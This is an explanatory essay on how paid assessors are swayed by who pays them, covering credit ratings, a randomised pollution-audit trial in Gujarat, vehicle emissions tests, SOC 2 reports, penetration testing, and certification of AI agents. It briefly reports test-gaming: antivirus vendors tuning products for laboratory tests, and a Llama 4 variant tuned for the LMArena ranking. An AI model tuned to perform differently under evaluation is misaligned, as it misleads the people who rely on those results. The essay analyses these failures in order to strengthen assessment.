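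### One agency changes its customers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both agencies were judging the same bond, a change in the economy or in the borrower should have affected both ratings.

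Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the study. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

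Higher ratings can still be accurate, however, because an issuer that pays an agency may also show it private forecasts and plans. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same changeover and found that the agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. Companies that the issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also later earned higher profits. Bonsall concludes that the ratings rose because the agencies had more information.

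Both explanations could be true. Ratings rose only where the issuer had more money at stake, which is suspicious, but weaker companies are also the ones about which private information is most useful. The two studies show that payment by the issuer changed the ratings. They show less clearly whether investors were worse off, and both describe a change from half a century ago.

Going back to subscriptions might not produce neutral ratings either, because an investor who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters leaned towards an investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

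### A third agency enters the market

Regulators and investors often call for more competition between rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn studied its effects by following the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could test whether Moody's and S&P rated differently where they faced more competition.

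In the study, ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. An increase in that share of 14 percentage points, one standard deviation across industries and years, was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time and accounted for changes in its finances. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

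The ratings also became less informative. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative. Speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Those figures come from one of several versions of the test, but bond prices showed a similar pattern, with ratings explaining less of the difference in interest rates where competition was stronger.

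Differences in how hard defaults were to predict do not seem to explain why ratings were weaker in industries where Fitch was strong. When Becker and Milbourn tried to predict defaults from company accounts alone, they did no worse in those industries. The results are also hard to explain by issuers choosing the most generous agency, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public US corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays them.

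*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) challenges this result. It found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Market share is also a crude measure of competition. The safest conclusion is probably that competition did not make corporate ratings better, and may have made them worse.

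### Mortgage ratings and the 2008 crisis

The corporate bond market was fairly favourable to honest ratings. In the years before 2008, the agencies earned more and more from securities that banks built out of mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layers could get a AAA rating even if many of the mortgages were risky.

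A few large banks brought in much of this business, and each could take its next deal to another agency. The banks also had more control over who rated their deals than a company issuing an ordinary bond has, because an agency can rate a listed company from its public accounts but could not rate a mortgage pool without the bank's data.

The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's rated about 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. Investors around the world had bought these securities as very safe assets, and the losses helped to bring down banks. Moody's employees told the inquiry that after the company became a separate listed business, managers pushed them to think about revenue and market share.

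Another cause was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, a mistake also made by many people with no ratings to sell. But honest error cannot explain everything. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) cites research which found that agencies facing competition gave mortgage-type securities higher ratings than their own models supported.

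The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends payment by issuers. It points out that even among these securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The ranking was useful, but investors also relied on the ratings to judge how likely default was. If AAA bonds default 10% of the time and BBB bonds 50%, the order is correct, but a pension fund that bought the AAA bonds as almost riskless has still been badly misled.

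In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing which agency first rated these securities. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board to assign an agency to each one. The issuer would still have paid, but agencies could no longer have won this work by giving generous ratings, and the board could have sent more of it to agencies whose ratings had been more accurate. Opponents worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement.

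The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never set up an assignment system, so there is no direct evidence on how assignment would have changed ratings. Researchers have, however, tested assignment on factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Does reputation keep a paid assessor honest?

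The agencies' main defence is that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. A former Moody's executive called the firm's track record its "bread and butter" in 1995. The argument is strengthened by how small a single fee is compared with an agency's revenue. In 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate bonds, or at most $212,500 for a bond of $500 million. Moody's had revenue of about $2.26 billion the year before. If exposure as a biased rater cost an agency of that size 1% of one year's revenue, or about $22.6 million, a 1% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of about $226,000, which is more than the fee for rating that bond.

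Concern for reputation should deter an agency from outrageous ratings more than from slightly generous ones, because slight generosity is harder to expose. If an agency gave AAA to a company on the edge of bankruptcy, everyone would soon know. But if it gives A to a company that deserves A−, nobody can prove it, because most companies with either grade repay their debts. Only a comparison of thousands of ratings can reveal the bias. Most of these studies found this slight generosity in corporate ratings.

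Herpfer and Maturana looked for this sort of leniency in loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but one from A to A− would have raised its interest by as much as $225,000 a year. If an agency cared only about the risk of default, the extra cost to its client should not affect its decision.

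When the cost of a downgrade rose by one standard deviation, the quarterly chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about 26% of the average. The effect was larger for the agencies' more profitable clients. It persisted when a collapse in commodity prices had plainly weakened some borrowers, so companies hiding bad news from the agencies are unlikely to be the full explanation.

These loans are much simpler than mortgage securities, which undermines the agencies' claim that complexity caused their errors. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's almost $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over their mortgage ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the effect, which had been largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more interest where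 a downgrade would be costly. They also sold those loans more quickly, to funds that did not demand the same compensation.

Reputation works better in some other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research which found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Analysts make short-term forecasts, so investors soon learn who was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years. The companies that analysts write about also do not pay them directly. Becker and Milbourn cite another study which found that a second agency's entry made insurers' ratings more informative, so the effect of competition may depend on how many agencies already exist.

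The risk of a severe loss of reputation may not influence the person who makes the decision. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the whole firm, so Andersen had good reason to be strict. But Enron was a large part of the careers of the Houston partners who ran its audit, while most of the loss fell on colleagues who had never worked on it. A firm can reduce this problem by letting specialists with no stake in the client overrule the local partner. Andersen had such specialists, but it removed one of them at Enron's request.

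Andersen's fall also made the threat of closure less believable to the remaining firms. Only four very large accounting firms are left, and they audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. If a government closed another, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor. Having more firms would make it easier to close a bad one, but if Becker and Milbourn are right about ratings, the firms might also compete by being lenient.

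AI assessors start from a weaker position than Moody's or Andersen did. There are few leading developers, so a single client can provide a large share of an assessor's income, and a new firm has little reputation to lose. Concern for reputation is most likely to keep assessors honest about claims that outsiders can soon check, such as whether a service refuses a certain kind of request. It is a poor safeguard when an assessor judges that a model is unlikely to cause a rare disaster, because that judgment could be wrong for years before anyone found out.

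## Factory pollution: a randomised trial of independent audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, outside auditors measure the pollution from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to test an assignment system like the one proposed for US rating agencies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the two-year trial, which compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories that were assigned auditors and did not pay them.

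### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside firm audit them every year. The state pollution board regulated about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

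Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The safeguards looked strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, its staff needed relevant degrees, and the board could ban it for filing false reports. A plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

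Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was not acting on them.

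### Too many readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

This pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or the government setting the limit at a level most plants already met. To find out, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning the plants. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were just under the limit, and 59% were above it.

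The engineers also found more very low pollution readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a plant's actual pollution, so even some of the cleanest plants got inaccurate reports.

Across all pollutants, the auditors reported 29% more of the readings as within the limit than the engineers did. Advance notice might explain some of the gap, because plants could have run cleaner on the day of the audit. It cannot explain most of it, because auditors in the reformed system also announced their visits, and there the gap nearly disappeared.

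### Four changes

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit.

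The trial also introduced back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew this percentage but not which readings the engineers would repeat. The colleges did their own audits only at the most polluting class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.

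In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise total fees.

| Question | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The government. | The same. |
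| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant. | The researchers, at random. |
| Who pays? | The plant. | A central fund, at a fixed rate. |
| What may the assessor see? | The plant and its emissions, on announced visits. | The same. |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor reports to the plant and the board. | The same. |
| Who must act on the result? | The plant, which the board can fine or close. | The same. |

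To compare the two groups, the researchers also needed accurate readings from plants under the old rules. Late in the second year, they had the engineers back-check a sample of those plants without telling the auditors in advance or passing the results to the board.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. But auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

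The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. These firms evidently could measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when they had a financial incentive to.

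The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

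The size of this reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that remained under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The board's penalties explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

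Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer some evidence on two of the parts, and arguments about how they fit together.

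When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose about 0.26 standard deviations above its existing trend. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else that changed at the start of that year could also explain the rise.

The back-checks also appear to have improved auditors' reporting. When the engineers began checking plants audited under the old rules, auditors who had recently had one of these plants checked reported more accurately at others, probably because they realised the engineers could check those too.

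Random assignment alone might not have worked, because a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it got. With back-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Without a fee that covered the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements. Assignment and central payment lower R in the inequality for a false pass, and back-checks raise p.

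Higher pay alone probably did little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old rules, but taking real readings instead of inventing them cost them about 26,000 more. Without monitoring, they could have kept the extra money and still invented readings.

### What made the reform easier in Gujarat

An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same pollutant by the same method. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat. A second assessor could send a service the same 500 dangerous requests and count the refusals, if the company had kept the tested version available. Repeating the work is much less useful when an assessor judges whether a model would behave well unobserved. Two assessors may disagree, and there is no agreed measurement to settle it, so it would be hard to tie their pay to accuracy.

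The reform also relied on a regulator with the authority to punish. In the year before the trial, the board cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Without this authority, more honest reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

Switching auditors every year was also fairly cheap, because measuring a factory's emissions takes only a few days. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an assessor, like a financial auditor, needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would probably also suit an AI assessor that had to learn a company's code and internal tools.

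Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors, and someone would then have to check the back-checkers too.

### Gujarat kept only part of the reform

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The High Court had created the audit system, so the board also needed the court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL says neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence who audits which plant.

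As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced the back-checks. Its officials read the auditors' reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that the reason may be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, the statewide version differs from the one tested, so the trial's results do not show how well it works. An assigned auditor no longer needs to please a plant to be hired again, but may run little risk in accepting a bribe or inventing a reading.

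Other states were slower to change. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt medium-risk factories from routine inspections if they submitted a report from an auditor the board had picked at random and paid. But officials there told 3ie that they were still following the older rules, under which factories certify their own compliance.

In August 2025, India's government issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But factories can also hire auditors themselves to check their compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). State boards will have trouble supervising the auditors, since 5,671 of the boards'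 11,562 posts were vacant in 2025.

A regulator may need auditors less for some pollutants. In many factories, Gujarat has installed devices that continuously send particulate readings, so nobody has to visit to take a sample. Someone still has to check that the factory hasn't tampered with the device.

### Garages that compete for drivers

Gujarat's trial took away the plants' choice of auditor. In New York State's vehicle emissions tests, by contrast, drivers chose the garage, and garages competed for them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so a garage could not attract drivers by charging less, but it could attract them by passing their cars.

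Garages earned only about $11 or $27 per test, depending on the area. Most also did repairs, and a loyal customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival cut failures by a little over 1%. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

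Two comparisons suggest that garages close together were not simply testing cleaner cars. The first involves 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The second comparison is between older and newer cars, which were tested under different rules. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but this also resets some of the car's internal checks. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so it was easier to pass an older car this way. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

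New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. The new garages had few regular customers and could not offer a cheaper test, and many closed within two years.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) provides stronger evidence from Chile, where the government decides how many companies can test vehicles in each area. The study covers more than 15 million tests of older vehicles. When a competitor entered, the pass rate at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the test rose by about 5 points, from 90%, so companies failed only about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution near the affected stations rose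 by about 20%, though growing traffic, the government's main reason for adding testers, may have caused some of this.

The increase was largest where a company gained its first competitor, and further entrants made little difference. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had many rivals within driving distance. It also fits the finding that credit ratings rose as a third large agency gained business. If AI assessment works the same way, a provider that can choose between just two assessors may already get most of the leniency that competition would produce.

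Barahona and colleagues recommend that companies bid to be the only tester in an area, as they do in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The bidding keeps prices down, and having only one tester stops drivers from shopping around for an easy pass. Where a single tester is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and charging a tax to switch.

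## Computer security: outside testers, certificates and vendors that are tested themselves

Some outside testers in computer security earn money only when they find a fault, whereas a garage in New York's emissions tests could win customers by passing their cars. Several kinds of outside check on software have developed, mostly because customers wanted them. Governments require some of them, but a company can usually sell a new program without any agency's approval.

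A bank buys antivirus software and firewalls from security vendors that are separate from the maker of its operating system, hires people to attack its network, and asks its suppliers for an accountant's report on their security. The vendors' products add a second layer of protection to the operating system's own, and the teams that make them probably have different blind spots.

Start-ups feel this demand from customers early. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes billboards and an LED truck at New York's Tech Week that warned start-ups their next customer would ask for an accountant's SOC 2 report. Scytale, which paid for the advertisements, profits from this worry because it sells help with getting the report, but the advertisements would make little sense if customers weren't asking for it.

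Private contracts can make a check almost compulsory. The card companies' security standard requires many businesses that handle card data to have testers attack their networks at least once a year. Governments also require some tests. Since January 2025, for example, the EU has required its most important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks at least every three years.

### Hiring someone to break in

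In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems. The two sides first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack and which methods they may not use. For instance, the testers might be allowed to trick staff into giving up a password, but not to crash the payment system.

The testers then map the network, look for a weakness and see how much further access it gives them. An old web server may hold little of value but contain a password that opens the customer database. A checklist might rate the old server and the stored password as minor problems, so the attempt to combine them is a large part of what the client pays for. Their report explains how to repeat each attack, and the testers try again after the company has fixed the faults.

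A successful break-in is close to proof that a system is insecure, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Suppose half of all systems like the client's have a serious hole, and testers find it 60% of the time. Out of 100 systems, 50 have a hole and the testers find 30 of them. The other 70 get a clean report, but 20 of those, or 29%, still have a hole. If the testers find only 20% of holes, 44% of the systems with clean reports have one, which is only slightly lower than the 50% rate before testing.

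A clean result means little unless the reader knows how good the testers are. A company can find out by planting flaws and counting how many the testers discover. It can also hire two teams and compare their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is 60 (20 × 15 / 5). The teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. If 12 flaws are on both lists, the estimate falls to 25, and only about two remain. This method assumes the teams work independently. If both use the same tools, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

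Real attackers also have advantages over hired ones. A test may last two weeks, while a criminal can keep trying for a year and use methods that the testers are forbidden to use. A program that was secure in March may be insecure in April because the company has changed it or someone has discovered a new kind of attack.

### Paying for each flaw

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw. Netscape ran an early one for its web browser in 1995. Google paid researchers $12 million in one year, according to Longpre.

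Bounties reverse the usual conflict of interest. An auditor may lose a client by reporting a serious fault, but bounty hunters are paid only if they report one, so they are tempted to exaggerate or to submit many poor reports. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end their bounty after a flood of worthless reports, many written by AI.

A year in which nobody claims the reward for finding a security flaw is encouraging only if capable people were looking. If the reward is $500, they probably weren't, and a criminal or an intelligence agency might pay far more for the same flaw. A large unclaimed reward is better evidence that the system is secure, though not proof.

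A company sets the rules of its own bug bounty and often asks researchers to stay silent until it has fixed the flaw. Some researchers instead set a deadline, which gives the vendor time to protect its users but stops it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's, normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details.

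### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

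The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the design of those controls was suitable on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

Suppose a company says it cancels employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. The auditor might check the records of 25 of the year's 200 leavers. If three accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor lists them as exceptions in the report and decides whether they are serious enough to qualify the opinion. A penetration tester would be more interested in whether one of those old accounts gave access to the customer database. Following written procedures doesn't guarantee that a company's software is secure, and isn't always necessary to make the company difficult to break into.

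SOC 2 has no official pass mark, though people often call it a certificate, and a buyer has to read the report to learn which systems it covers. It also leaves out most of what worries people about AI. For example, an auditor could confirm that a provider reviews every change to its model without learning whether the model gives dangerous advice.

| Question | Penetration test | Bug bounty | SOC 2 report |
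|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company and the testers agree on the scope. | The company writes the rules. | The AICPA sets the criteria, and the company chooses its controls. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company. | Researchers choose themselves, unless the company invites them. | The company, from licensed accounting firms. |
| Who pays? | The company, usually a set fee. | The company, for each flaw. | The company. |
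| What may the assessor see? | Anything from the public website to the source code. | Usually what a customer can see. | Documents, staff and samples of records. |
| Who controls publication? | The company. | Usually the company, though a researcher can give up the reward and publish. | The company, which shows the report to customers in confidence. |
| Who must act on the result? | The company, if a customer or regulator insists. | The company decides. | Customers decide whether to buy. |

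### The Delve allegations

A company chooses and pays its own SOC 2 auditor, so SOC 2 has the same weakness as the medical certificates and credit ratings. In some ways the weakness is worse here, because many buyers ask only whether a supplier has a report, so a start-up that needs one to close a sale has little reason to pay for a demanding auditor.

Delve, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous critic called DeepDelver, who works for one of its clients, accused it of selling fake compliance. According to DeepDelver, someone emailed a few hundred clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. The most serious allegations, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026),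 are that some audits had conclusions before the period under review had ended, and that reports described controls as effective without evidence.

Delve denies this. It says that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. These remain allegations, and nobody knows how common such practices are. Delve is right that an accounting firm has to sign a SOC 2 opinion, so if the allegations are true, the firms that signed must also have failed to do their own checking.

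Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to check what a report covers, how old it is, what has changed since and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. An absence of security incidents across hundreds of companies should also make them curious. This is sensible advice, but buyers lose much of the benefit of an audit if they have to investigate every auditor themselves.

Accounting firms also review one another's work, normally every three years. The AICPA planned to supervise the reviews of SOC 2 work more closely from June 2026, according to CertPro, a compliance company. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, the Journal of Accountancy reports. But a firm generally chooses and pays its own reviewer, so the review has some of the same conflict of interest as the audit. PCAOB inspectors, who check audits of public companies, do not depend on the firms they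 inspect in this way.

### Antivirus products tuned for the test

Security vendors also need checking, partly because their software has deep access to the computers it runs on. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

Independent laboratories test antivirus products against collections of malicious software and publish the scores. On 30 April 2015, three of them, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of cheating. Qihoo's product contained four detection engines. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* explains that in the versions Qihoo submitted for testing, an engine from another company, Bitdefender, was on and Qihoo's own engine was off.

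Qihoo's customers got the opposite default settings from those in the version the laboratories tested, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). The laboratories thought the customers' settings would protect users considerably less well and raise more false alarms, and they withdrew all of Qihoo's certifications for that year. Qihoo denied sending them a different version and pulled out of their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

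About a week later, the laboratories accused a second Chinese company, Tencent, of tuning its antivirus product for their tests, according to Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results*. This time, all recent public versions contained the tuning. In a statement that SweX reposted on a rival vendor's forum, the laboratories said the changes had minimal benefit for normal users and might reduce their protection. The laboratories revoked the affected awards and promised stricter controls.

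A laboratory could catch a vendor like Qihoo by obtaining the product as an ordinary customer and comparing it with the submitted version. That would not have worked with Tencent, which gave customers and testers the same software. To catch that kind of tuning, a laboratory needs tests that the vendor cannot predict.

AI has had a case similar to Qihoo's. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it came second, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so this was less deceptive than what the laboratories accused Qihoo of, but anyone who looked only at the ranking got the wrong idea of the public version.

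### NSS Labs and the right to test

A vendor can also try to stop a test altogether. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, used a clause that forbade customers to publish reviews without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the clause.

The dispute between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike was less clear-cut. NSS Labs, a Texas company, tested security products and sold the results. CrowdStrike had paid NSS for private tests but did not want its product in a public comparison. When NSS tested it anyway, CrowdStrike sued in February 2017, arguing that its contract and licence terms prohibited the test. A federal judge refused to block publication, and NSS released the results.

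CrowdStrike and NSS settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew its results and admitted that the test was incomplete, that it had not configured the product properly and that the findings were inaccurate. CrowdStrike's complaint about the quality of the test therefore had some merit, whether or not it was right to try to stop publication.

In September 2018, NSS had filed its own suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body of vendors and testers. NSS alleged that the vendors had conspired to boycott testers who did not follow the body's standard, and that they used licence terms to prevent independent tests. The defendants rejected the claims. The settlement ended the claims against CrowdStrike, and NSS dropped the rest of the case in December 2019, so no court ruled on whether the alleged boycott was illegal. NSS closed in October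 2020, citing the pandemic.

A vendor should be able to point out that a tester has switched off half the product, but it does not need a veto to do so. Brundage and colleagues propose giving AI companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, with safeguards to keep the companies from influencing its conclusions. If a company and a tester still disagree, the tester could publish the company's objection alongside the result and let readers judge.

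### Accountants and AI agents

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

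The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard. For AIUC-1, an outside auditor reviews an agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited auditors. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. The combination gives a buyer evidence about both the company's procedures and the agent's behaviour, which neither an ordinary SOC 2 report nor a penetration test would provide alone.

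These tests have limits. If an agent resisted 3,000 random prompts of a certain kind, one could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who gets 10,000 tries might still succeed, and the calculation doesn't cover new kinds of prompts. An agent can also change a lot in three months.

The bigger concern is that one organisation, AIUC, launched the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance. It does take some care over the auditors. Before fully accrediting Sensiba, for instance, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. But Sensiba has a commercial reason not to criticise the organisation that accredits it, and nobody in this arrangement seems to be responsible for checking AIUC's own tests.

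Companies with certified products also have a say in the standard. The accounting firm KPMG had one of its AI agents certified and announced that it would join the group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape AIUC-1. The group's members have useful knowledge, and many have reason to want a strict standard because they also buy AI agents, but a firm whose own agent needs recertifying has reason to want a lenient one.

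Insurance might improve these incentives. If AIUC has to pay part of the claims when a certified agent causes damage, a false pass costs it money directly. This raises L in the earlier inequality, and p is high for any loss that leads to a claim. The incentive disappears if AIUC passes all the risk to other insurers, and it does not cover harms the policy excludes.

Such exclusions are common. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in US insurers' general liability policy filings by mid-2026. Some AI-specific policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so a company that switches models may lose its cover.

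Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering promising but warns that better methods do not guarantee credible results. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and undergo independent quality reviews. Desai's company, Schellman, was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor and would gain from more demand for such work, but it would also have to meet those requirements.

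### Protecting people who look for flaws

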